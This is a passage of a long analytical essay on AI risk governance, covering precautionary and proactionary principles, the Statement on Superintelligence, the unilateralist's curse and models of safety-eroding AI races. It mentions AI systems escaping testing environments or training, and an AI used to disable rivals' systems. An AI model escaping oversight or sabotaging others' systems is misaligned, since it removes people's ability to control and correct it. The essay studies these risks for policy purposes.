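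A fixed trigger would not be enough, because the precaution may exceed it too. If the pause had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the regulator would have to set the trigger above 2%, and a launch with a 5% chance would still exceed it. If the pause were as dangerous as the launch, no trigger would rule out the launch but allow the pause, so the principle could not justify the pause. Steel allows that a measure taken as a precaution, such as a pre-emptive war, may fail this requirement.

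If several precautions pass, Steel's efficiency requirement favours the one that costs least. He adds that officials must not compare costs in a way that makes uncertainty an excuse for endless delay. His version answers the objection that precaution is incoherent. But regulators who use it need at least a rough idea of how dangerous the precaution is compared with the launch, and people often disagree about that.

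Taleb and colleagues have more trouble with Sunstein's objection. If a ban had even a tiny chance of leading to extinction, perhaps through a war over enforcement or a plague that AI could have stopped, its expected harm would also be infinite. Their second argument would then give no reason to prefer the ban to the launch. They would need to show that the ban poses no real risk of ruin, or compare the probabilities of extinction from the ban and the launch after all.

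### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). It grew out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. He thinks precaution favours the status quo, gives too much weight to worst cases and treats regulation as harmless. He argues that if people had applied it widely in the past, they would have gone without chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

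The text announces nine component rules and then lists ten. The table applies them to someone who proposes a halt to AI.

| Component | What the proposer of a halt would have to do |
|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Accept the burden of proof |
| Objectivity | Publish an explicit forecast of the danger and let independent reviewers check it |
| Comprehensiveness | Compare the halt with all reasonable alternatives, including no action, and estimate the benefits lost |
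| Openness | Take account of everyone affected and let them contribute |
| Simplicity | Use a method no more complex than necessary |
| Triage | Explain why the danger should come before known and proven threats |
| Symmetrical treatment | Judge AI by the same standard as natural dangers such as disease |
| Proportionality | Show that the harm is both severe and significantly probable, and that the halt is no stricter than it needs to be |
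| Prioritisation | Show how the danger ranks, with more weight for harms that are immediate, more certain or irreversible |
| Renewal | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision |

This heavy burden rules out a ban with no provision for review, but a fixed pause with a published forecast and a review date could meet it.

The proposer would also have to show that milder measures are not enough. The measures More suggests are industry standards, self-regulation, public scorecards and pressure from investors. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 takes much the same approach, with outside evaluators and board oversight. More also prefers to deal with side effects through compensation and repair. He points out that under common law people are liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

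In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska go further than Max More. He defends a freedom to innovate, while they come closer to defending a duty to take risks on humanity's behalf. They want the welfare state to encourage such risks and support the people who lose by them. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, this view makes promoting humanity, rather than protecting it, a government's first aim.

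Supporters also appeal to history. Econlib (2007) argues that preventing progress is as much a loss as visible damage, even though people never see what they missed, and that anyone looking back to the year 1000 will be glad that proaction won. The point about unseen losses is sound, and Sunstein accepts it too. The historical record is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be here to look back if it had happened.

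### Learning from a mistake nobody survives

"Learning by acting", which More recommends, means trying a technology, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, contrast people who would act and fix problems along the way with people who would resolve them beforehand. They add that a person's preference likely depends on who benefits and who is harmed.

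The counterpart to Sunstein's objection is that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Taleb and colleagues write that evidence of ruin comes too late by definition. More's other remedies also require survivors. After an extinction, no court could hold the developer liable, and Fuller and Lipińska's welfare state would have nobody to support. Even if people survived a catastrophe, the damages could far exceed what any company could pay.

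Defenders can answer that More's rules already allow for this. The proportionality rule permits restrictions when a harm is severe and has a significant probability, and a 5% chance of extinction seems to qualify. It discounts harms that people can adapt to, but nobody can adapt to extinction. More also gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. But other rules, triage and prioritisation, put proven threats before hypothetical ones and favour immediate dangers over distant ones and more certain dangers over less certain ones. More does not say how to rank a danger that is both irreversible and unproven, the case that matters most for AI.

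A second answer is that the first serious failure need not be fatal. If dangerous systems usually cause smaller accidents first, critics can use those accidents to meet their burden of proof. The escapes from testing environments in the summer of 2026 are evidence of this kind. This answer fails for any system that causes no smaller accidents before a fatal one.

Defenders can also argue that stagnation may be fatal, since natural dangers continue during a ban. But Taleb and colleagues think life's long survival shows that natural dangers are very unlikely to end it in any given year. The case against waiting is stronger for dangers that people create, such as engineered diseases, although AI could make some of those worse.

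### The Statement on Superintelligence and its opponents

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in history, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause requested in a 2023 open letter.

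The Statement is a strong form of precaution, because development stays illegal until someone shows that it is safe. It sets two conditions for lifting the ban but defines neither. A "broad" consensus might mean two thirds of scientists or nearly all of them. The scientists might be AI researchers in general or only safety specialists, who tend to give higher estimates of the risk.

An independent body could make the first condition measurable by asking a group of experts, chosen in advance, about a detailed plan for building a particular system. The condition might be met if nine in ten put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Current opinion is far from this. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, half of respondents put the risk at 5% or more, though the question was about AI progress in general. Because the condition includes the words "will be done", experts would have to expect not only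 that a safe method would exist, but also that the developers would use it properly and protect the system from theft.

Much of the evidence would have to come from theory and weaker systems, because the ban would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. AI researchers have nothing like the physics that ruled out igniting the air with an atomic bomb, so the first condition might remain unmet for decades. Supporters can reply that this would be the right result if nobody knew how to build superintelligence safely, and that developers could keep improving other kinds of AI in the meantime.

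The second condition gives the public authority alongside scientists. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post, quotes a poll in which 64% of people thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Large majorities for a specific plan, in repeated polls across many countries, would be good evidence of buy-in. Referendums or votes in parliaments might be too. But the Statement leaves open which countries count, and whether one large country could maintain the ban for everyone else.

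More would object that the Statement doesn't require anyone to check whether its conditions have been met. A review every two years would satisfy his renewal rule without weakening the ban. Steel would also ask whether enforcing a worldwide ban could itself cause a catastrophe.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes the opposite position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He names the precautionary principle as an enemy and argues that slowing AI will cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder. Like More, he counts the benefits lost by waiting. But he leaves out More's rules on objectivity and proportionality, since he does not estimate the chance of catastrophe or state how high it would have to be for him to accept a delay. The Statement at least names two things that would change its signatories' policy, though vaguely.

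A government that generally prefers rapid deployment may still take precautions against a particular model. The Trump administration's framework of March 20, 2026, as quoted in The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), favours "accelerating deployment of AI applications across sectors" and overriding state AI laws. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

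AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) makes a more moderate case against precaution. It argues that rules based on the principle were designed for an older kind of AI and do not suit large language models, and it recommends regulating specific applications case by case. Case-by-case regulation could work well for a medical chatbot, but it would do little about a model that escapes during training, before it has any application to regulate.

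### Which end of the range counts?

In the running example, we can represent the two principles by the two ends of the narrower range. A precautionary laboratory would then act as if the chance of catastrophe were 20%. Launching now would be worth −120 units and testing first 24.8, so it would test. A proactionary laboratory would act as if the chance were 1%. Launching now would be worth 89 units and testing first 78.2, so it would launch.

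The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to change the laboratory's starting risk estimate. A precautionary laboratory could launch once its estimate had fallen from 20% to below 2.3%. Passing the test twice would lower it to about 1.2%, provided the test's errors were independent. For a proactionary laboratory, a single failed test would raise the estimate from 1% to 7.5%, well above the level at which caution is the better choice. But that laboratory has no reason to run the test, because at a 1% risk it expects to lose almost 11 units by waiting for the result. Its critics have a strong reason to run the test, but they probably don't have access to the system.

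This reading simplifies both principles. When the risk starts at 20%, a laboratory that tests first will launch after passing one test, with about a 5% chance of catastrophe remaining. No supporter of strong precaution would call that proof of safety, and Taleb and colleagues would not accept 1.2% either. A laboratory that picks the lowest credible figure has not made the objective forecast that More asks for.

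Under Arcuri's shared burden, the critics would first have to produce credible evidence that the risk might be above 2.3%, which is much easier than proving that it is. The laboratory would then have to run the test and publish the result. With a range of 1% to 20%, the laboratory would test first, and the critics could make their case without access to the system.

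## Allowing for everyone else who could act

So far we have assumed that one laboratory decides alone. But several companies may hold similar systems, and everyone faces the danger as soon as one company launches its own. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that harmful steps happen too often in such situations, even if every actor judges well on average and cares only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

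"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of Australia, which had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. One overly optimistic person was enough to cause this, even if everyone else had decided against introducing rabbits.

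### Honest mistakes and too many launches

In the model, *N* actors each consider a step whose true value is *V*. Each sees *V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the result is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the step is harmful, one actor declines with probability *F*(−*V*), and all of them decline with probability *F*(−*V*)^*N*. The chance that somebody takes the step is therefore

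*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

In the running example, launching at a 20% chance of catastrophe is worth −120 units. Suppose laboratories' estimates of this value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 120 units, or about 11 percentage points of risk. A laboratory then launches if it estimates the risk at less than one in eleven.

| Laboratories that could launch | Chance that at least one does | Expected value (units) |
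|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −19 |
| 2 | 29% | −35 |
| 4 | 50% | −60 |
| 5 | 58% | −69 |
| 10 | 82% | −99 |

No laboratory in the table is reckless or biased. The average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one. With five laboratories, the highest estimate is about 140 units too high on average, so a launch worth −120 typically looks slightly worthwhile to the most optimistic laboratory.

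Extra laboratories also make good launches more likely, so they cause a problem only when nobody should launch. At a 5% risk, launching is worth 45 units, and a single laboratory with the same scatter of errors would wrongly hold back 35% of the time. The chance that all five would hold back is less than 1%.

Wider disagreement makes the problem worse. With five laboratories and a 20% risk, the chance of a launch rises from 11% to 84% as the standard deviation rises from 60 to 240 units. Published estimates of the danger from AI run from almost zero to more than 95%, so a wide scatter seems realistic.

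Being able to test first reduces the problem, because a laboratory with that option should launch untested only if it estimates the risk at below about 2.3%. At a true risk of 20% and the original scatter in estimates, this lowers the chance that any of five laboratories launches untested from 58% to 24%.

### Judging as if everyone else had declined

A laboratory can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, since otherwise someone else will release a similar system anyway. It should therefore estimate the value of launching on the assumption that all the others have considered it and declined. If they are as well informed as it is, their refusal is evidence that it has missed something.

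Bostrom and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. An actor is decisive if it is the most optimistic and all the others decline. The probabilities it should use are

P(*V* | decisive) = P(decisive | *V*) × P(*V*) / P(decisive).

The others are more likely to decline when *V* is low, so the rule moves probability towards low values.

The right amount of extra caution depends on how valuable such steps usually are. The paper assumes that their true values average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors in actors' estimates have the same spread. A lone actor should then act whenever its estimate is positive. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above about 0.54, and with four, only if it is above about 1.

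The figure of 0.54 is the estimate at which an actor has no reason to prefer acting to holding back. An actor with that estimate should first halve it to 0.27, because half of the variance in estimates is error. Assuming that the other actor has declined then lowers it by another 0.27, to zero.

This caution prevents many mistakes and gives up little benefit. When four actors use the threshold of 1, the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. If the step is worth +1, somebody still takes it 94% of the time.

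If the standard deviation is 120 units, each of two laboratories should launch only if it values a launch at more than about 65 units, which means it must estimate the risk at below 3.2%. With four laboratories the threshold is 120 units, and since a safe launch is worth only 100, none of them should launch on its own judgement. These figures are a rough guide, because the paper's assumptions put no upper limit on what a step can be worth.

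Bidders at an auction have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. If several companies bid for the right to drill for oil in the same place, the one that most overestimates the oil will probably win and pay too much. A careful bidder therefore assumes that everyone else estimated less, and bids what the site would be worth in that case. The economist Richard Thaler (1988) quotes Capen, Clapp and Campbell on oil auctions. They thought a company might feel fine after winning against two or three rivals but should feel ill after winning against fifty.

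Thaler adds that more rivals also give a bidder a reason to bid higher, because it gets nothing unless it outbids them. A laboratory concerned only with the common good has no such reason, because it doesn't care who launches.

### Can rational actors escape the curse?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, accepts the paper's formal result but argues that people often forget that the curse applies in full only to actors who follow their own impression without asking when their choice would matter.

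The essay's example is a group of scientists who have discovered something that might be dangerous to publish. Each has an impression of whether publication would do good, and any one of them can reveal the discovery by writing a paper. If they all follow their own impressions, a scientist who favours publication should reason that writing the paper matters only if all the others think it is a bad idea, and should therefore stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think. The others' silence is then no longer evidence against publication, and the scientist is back to trusting a favourable impression.

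The solution is for each actor who favours acting to do so only with some probability. With 15 scientists, impressions that are right 75% of the time and equal concern about both kinds of mistake, each scientist who favours publication should write the paper about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all follow their impressions, but a beneficial paper stays unwritten about 18% of the time. If the scientists could vote, they would make each mistake less than 2% of the time.

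In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proves that if actors share the same goals and the same kind of evidence but cannot communicate, none of them can improve the expected result by departing alone from the best strategy they could all follow. The proof does not cover actors who want different things, such as companies that each want to be first.

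The same reasoning applies to laboratories that test before launching. Suppose that five laboratories hold similar systems, which are either all safe or all unsafe, and that each runs its own test with independent errors. Each test misses 20% of unsafe systems, so if the systems are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. At a 20% risk, testing first was worth 24.8 units when one laboratory decided. If all five launch whenever their own system passes, it is worth about

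(0.8 × 90) − (0.2 × 0.67 × 1,000) = −62.

A plan that is sensible for one laboratory is therefore dangerous when five follow it separately. A laboratory whose system passed should consider the case where the other four failed, in which the chance of catastrophe is above 99%. If the laboratories cannot communicate, each does best by launching at random after only about 16% of passes, which makes the plan worth about 9 units. No company is likely to decide this by lottery, but a stricter test could have a similar effect. Pooling the results and following the majority would be worth almost 60 units, so the laboratories lose far more by not communicating than they can recover by being careful separately.

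### Which AI decisions fit the model

The curse affects a decision when a single actor can settle the outcome for everyone and several actors are in that position.

| Decision | What settles the outcome | Whose estimate prevails | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a system | One launch | The laboratory most optimistic about launching | Too many launches |
| A joint halt | One refusal | The party most doubtful about halting | Too few joint halts |
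| Forcing everyone to stop | One actor with the means | The actor most alarmed by AI | Too many forced stops |
| One laboratory's own halt | It settles nothing while others can launch | No single laboratory's | None from the curse |

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible choice that one actor can make for everyone, because nobody can recall the copies. Several developers may be able to publish similar capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well.

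The curse is milder when a developer can withdraw its model, but it remains because harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues add that actors who disagree about a reversible step may waste resources doing and undoing it.

A joint halt requires everyone to take part, so one refusal is enough to prevent it. The paper calls such situations spoiler cases and compares them to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest difference of opinion about the common good.

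The mathematics of a joint halt is the same with the sign reversed. At a 20% risk, preventing a launch is worth 120 units. If a halt needs the agreement of five laboratories and their estimates scatter as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses, and the laboratory that refuses is the one that would have launched. The curse therefore leads to too many launches in both settings, because the most optimistic laboratory decides the outcome in each. A laboratory with doubts about a joint halt should judge it as if all the others had agreed, and ask what they know.

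Keeping a halt going is harder than this, because most agreements between sovereign parties need every signature to begin but let any party leave. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a model of how agreements form and dissolve, gives the Paris climate agreement as an example. If five laboratories voted on a halt, then voted again a year later using entirely fresh estimates, the chance that all five would support it both times is only 18%, the same as the chance that ten laboratories would agree once. In practice, their second estimates would resemble their first, so an agreement that survived the first vote would be more likely to survive the next.

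If several actors could instead force everyone else to stop, the curse would leave the decision to the most pessimistic of them. A government might sabotage data centres around the world, for example, or a company might use its most powerful system to disable its rivals' systems. Suppose the real risk is only 1%, so launching is worth 89 units, and five governments could each prevent it permanently. With the same scatter of estimates, the chance that at least one does so is about 73%. A government considering such a step should therefore assume that every other government with the means has decided against it.

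The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was a much weaker step, because officials could lift it and soon began to. The correction applies as much to an actor who wants to stop AI everywhere by force as to one who wants to launch it.

A laboratory that halts only its own work does not settle the outcome. If one of five laboratories drops out, the chance of a harmful launch in the model falls from 58% to 50%, and the other four can still launch. Although the laboratory that halts is acting alone, the unilateralist's curse gives it no reason to avoid halting.

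The same fact limits what a lone halt can achieve. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to publish a model's weights or restrict access. Restricting access delays only people who cannot get a comparable model another way. In the baseline, a well-resourced adversary finds a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, whereas the many smaller organisations that defend computer systems take about 1.43 years. These times are assumptions, but they illustrate how one laboratory's restraint might cause only a limited delay, and might even delay defenders longer than attackers.

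The exception is a laboratory so far ahead that nobody else could build its system for years. If it halted, that would keep the system from being built for a while. But because no one else could launch, there would be no group in which the most extreme estimate could prevail, and the laboratory could rely on the methods for a single decision-maker.

### When the assumptions fail

The figures for the curse assume independent errors. AI laboratories hire from the same universities, read the same research and use similar tests, so they probably share many mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the chance that at least one of five laboratories launches at a 20% risk falls from 58% to about 41%. For ten laboratories, it falls from 82% to about 54%. If they share every error, the chance is 16% regardless of the number of laboratories.

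Shared errors also make a smaller correction sufficient, but they do not make any laboratory's judgement more accurate. A laboratory may be reassured by its rivals' agreement when they have only made the same mistake.

Profit is a separate source of error. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that self-interested actors can go wrong either because their interests differ from everyone else's or because they misjudge those interests. Commey models a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus whatever share of the harm it bears.

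Suppose that each laboratory in the running example counts the whole gain from a safe launch but only half of the loss from a catastrophe. At a 20% risk, launching then seems to be worth

(0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 500) = −20.

With the usual scatter of errors, a single laboratory launches 43% of the time instead of 16%, and the chance that at least one of five launches rises from 58% to 94%. A laboratory that assumed everyone else had declined would correct for the scatter but not for the missing half of the loss. Rivalry can make a launch even more likely, since a laboratory may launch because it expects a competitor to.

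The set of actors the model starts with may also be biased toward optimism. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people are unable to take a step only because they judged it harmful and never developed the means. This probably applies to AI, since people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build are less likely to found a company to build it. The laboratories capable of launching it are therefore not a neutral sample of informed opinion. A laboratory that asks who else has declined should also count some of the people who stayed out of the field for this reason.

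Pessimism could in principle cancel out the curse. If every actor overestimated the danger, having several of them would make it more likely that somebody took a step worth taking. The 2013 version mentions this possibility but suggests it may be rare. The pessimism would match the strength of the curse only by coincidence, and the curse would eventually outweigh it as the number of actors grew.

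The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the step has the same value whoever takes it. One company may train its system more carefully than another, protect it better against theft or share the benefits more widely. A careful laboratory's decision can then matter even if someone else would launch, because its system may be less dangerous than the alternative, so the laboratory can no longer consider only the case in which everyone else declines.

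This is a limit on the model, but it is also a convenient argument for any laboratory that wants to launch. Several laboratories may each sincerely believe that they are the careful one, and they cannot all be right. Each laboratory's estimate of its own care contains some error, and the one that overrates itself most is the most likely to launch because of it.

### What people do in experiments

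The correction requires people to draw a conclusion from something that has not happened, which they often fail to do. Moser (2019), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, cites evidence that bidders overpay because they do not draw inferences from hypothetical events such as winning the auction.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from an experiment by Holt and Sherman that support this explanation. Participants made offers to a seller who knew what an item was worth, so the seller's acceptance gave information about its value. In one version, rational buyers would have offered about 3.00, but the average offer was 3.78. In another, rational buyers would have offered about 1.00, but the average was only 0.74. When there was nothing to infer from acceptance, the average was 2.03, almost exactly the rational offer of 2.00, so the participants were not simply too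 eager to buy.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the unilateralist's curse with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could impose an outcome had the same goal but different information.

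People usually imposed the outcome too often, acting when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and this sometimes stopped them from taking a step that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

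In one game, a prize was equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player received a private hint and knew how likely it was to be right. If any player chose B, the group had to open B. Otherwise it opened A. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of this game, uses rough approximations to Lewis and colleagues' results. In a group of three playing for one cent, the average player needed to be about 76% sure before choosing B, close to the best threshold of 75%. In a group of 40, the average was still only about 77%, although the best threshold was about 96%. A prize of one dollar raised the average threshold by a little over four percentage points, so people in the smallest groups were slightly too cautious.

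Only a few companies can now build the most advanced AI, and they know that the stakes are high. The experiments found the least excess under these conditions. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because responsibility inside a company is spread over many people, and fear of blame does little to restrain someone who expects the launch to go well. The experiments also suggest that if the number of capable laboratories grows, their caution will not keep pace.

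Some evidence suggests that practice helps. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which companies behaved impressively rationally. It also cites a jury experiment in which individual members took account of when their vote would matter, although the theory predicted the group's verdict less well. Companies that bid regularly can learn from overpaying, but a laboratory deciding whether to launch the first superintelligence would have no such experience.

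### Institutions, mavericks and the case for acting alone

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. An actor concerned for the common good should act alone, or spoil a joint effort alone, less often, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. Actors can comply by assuming that everyone else has declined, by voting, or by deferring to others.

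Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society already controls the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of development exist to catch such dangers. Markets also benefit when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even if most of those people are right. In such cases, applying the correction to every individual decision could do more harm than good.

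Armstrong sees three situations in which the curse still matters: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. He names future AI as an example of all three. Evidence about extreme harm is scarce, so people rely on theories and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse. AI has advanced a lot since he wrote, but in the United States companies still make most launch decisions under voluntary commitments. If a dangerous system reaches the public, it may be too late for anyone to reject it.

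A more hostile reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, appeals to history, citing Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, among others. It argues that people who defy their contemporaries already risk punishment, lost funding and lost friends, so another rule favouring conformity would slow progress further. It also argues that where special caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, and that anyone who wants to prevent a particular step should therefore explain the specific harm.

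Bostrom and his co-authors concede much of the historical point. They write that it is "not at all clear" that history would have gone better if everyone had followed the principle, since mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as progress. The 2013 version calls it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church. The 2016 paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have.

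"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several possible explanations for the apparent benefits of lone action in the past. People may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. People may also have been too deferential, in which case the curse offset that bias. The 2013 version adds that the good results may have been luck, because the many gambles on science and invention were not independent and together amounted to one large bet that happened to turn out well. None of this proves that the historical benefits were an illusion, and the paper acknowledges that removing only the curse could make things worse if the pressure to conform is still strong.

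Several of the historical cases also do not fit the model well. The curse is a problem for people who share a goal and differ only in their estimates. The Church and Galileo had different goals, and many officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the policies the papers exposed. Stanislav Petrov, another of the essay's heroes, was a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. He is famous for declining to set off an irreversible response, so he is a poor example for anyone who wants to take an irreversible step.

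As commenters on the essay object, the past benefits of mavericks are weak evidence about technologies whose effects are global and irreversible, because most mavericks could be wrong without ruining everyone else's chances.

The strength of existing restraints matters too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that science now rewards originality and being first, so scientists may have little bias left against acting alone. AI companies have the same incentives, plus commercial ones. The essay's point about social pressure applies more strongly to an employee who wants to warn the public than to an executive who wants to launch.

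The principle could also help the wrong people. Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses who each believe their cartel serves the common good. If each defers to the others, the cartel becomes more stable, and society may be worse off. A group of AI companies could likewise defer to one another and keep a danger secret. An employee who considers revealing it should ask what informed outsiders would want, as well as what colleagues have decided. The employee might still be wrong, and a leak that included model weights or instructions for a weapon would be as irreversible as a launch. But if the employee discloses only a warning, other people can examine the evidence and reject the warning.

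## Predicting what rivals do if one actor stops

A laboratory that tests its system for a year gives its rivals a year in which to launch theirs. In the running example at 5% risk, launching now is worth 45 units and testing first is worth 66.95, but the second figure assumes that nobody else launches during the test. Suppose that a rival does so with probability *q*, and that its system carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A safe launch that year is worth 90 units, so the rival's launch is worth

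(0.9 × 90) − (0.1 × 1,000) = 81 − 100 = −19.

Suppose too that a second system would add nothing, so the laboratory then keeps its own on the shelf. Testing first is now worth

66.95 × (1 − *q*) − 19*q* = 66.95 − 85.95*q*,

which falls below 45 when *q* is above about 26%. On these figures, a laboratory that sees a one in three chance of its rival going first should launch untested.

### What "better us than them" assumes

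This reasoning depends on the laboratory's system being safer than the rival's. The table shows how likely the rival must be to launch before launching now is better than testing.

| Laboratory's own risk | Rival's risk | Launch now if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 10% | 87% |

A laboratory that believes the second row when the fourth is true will launch far too readily. It will also have trouble noticing the mistake, because it knows its own precautions in detail but its rival's mostly by reputation.

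The calculation also assumes that launching first stops the rival's launch. If the rival launches anyway, the world runs both risks. Both systems are then safe only 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time, if their failures are independent, and the outcome is worth

(0.855 × 100) − (0.145 × 1,000) = −59.5.

That is much worse than the −19 units from the rival's launch alone. If launching first has no effect on the rival, launching now is worth 45 − 104.5*q*, which is less than testing first at every value of *q*. A more determined rival then makes the case for waiting stronger. (Independence matters here. If the laboratory's system could fail only in cases where the rival's would fail too, launching now would be better once *q* passed about 71%, because the second system would add no danger and the benefits would arrive a year sooner.)

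Launching first may stop the rival only some of the time. If failures are independent and the rival has an even chance of launching during the test, going first is worthwhile only if it would stop the rival at least about 60% of the time. An overwhelming technical advantage might stop the rival that often. An ordinary product launch could instead speed competitors up by showing them what is possible and giving their investors a reason to hurry. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

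Rivals make the same calculation about each other. For example, two laboratories might each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, when a launch by either would stop the other. If each thinks the other is more than 26% likely to launch, both will launch and prove each other right. If each is confident that the other will test, both will test. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the laboratories' expectations of each other and whether they can check them.

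### Why a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut their precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

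Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team wins with probability 1/*n*, and its own victory is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams make matters worse because each is less likely to win. A team that expects to lose anyway has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own victory would be, while the advantage it gets from cutting a corner stays the same.

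The table applies the formulas to the case *µ* = 2, where the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information raises the chance of disaster because teams learn when the race is close. When all capabilities are public, the second team can overtake the leader only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than *Δ*, the capability gap between them. This stops being worthwhile for the second team once the leader lowers its own safety to *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level. A leader that is barely ahead must therefore give up nearly all its precautions, while one that is far ahead can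 be careful. Teams that cannot see how close the race is don't have this reason to reduce safety so far.

Both results have exceptions. More information can lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At a *µ* of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

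The model depends heavily on the assumption that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. If work on alignment also makes systems more useful, some of the pressure to neglect safety disappears. The model also assumes that teams cannot talk to each other and that the winner cannot stop to test its system once it is ahead. The dangerous information in the model is about capabilities, which is a reason to be careful about publishing how close the race is. It is not a reason to hide what precautions each company takes, because a company that could confirm that its rival was testing would have more reason to test too.

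### When the catastrophe drops out

People often assume that a large enough catastrophe would frighten everyone out of racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players compete to deploy a system worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and succeeds with probability *π*. If it fails, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

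leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

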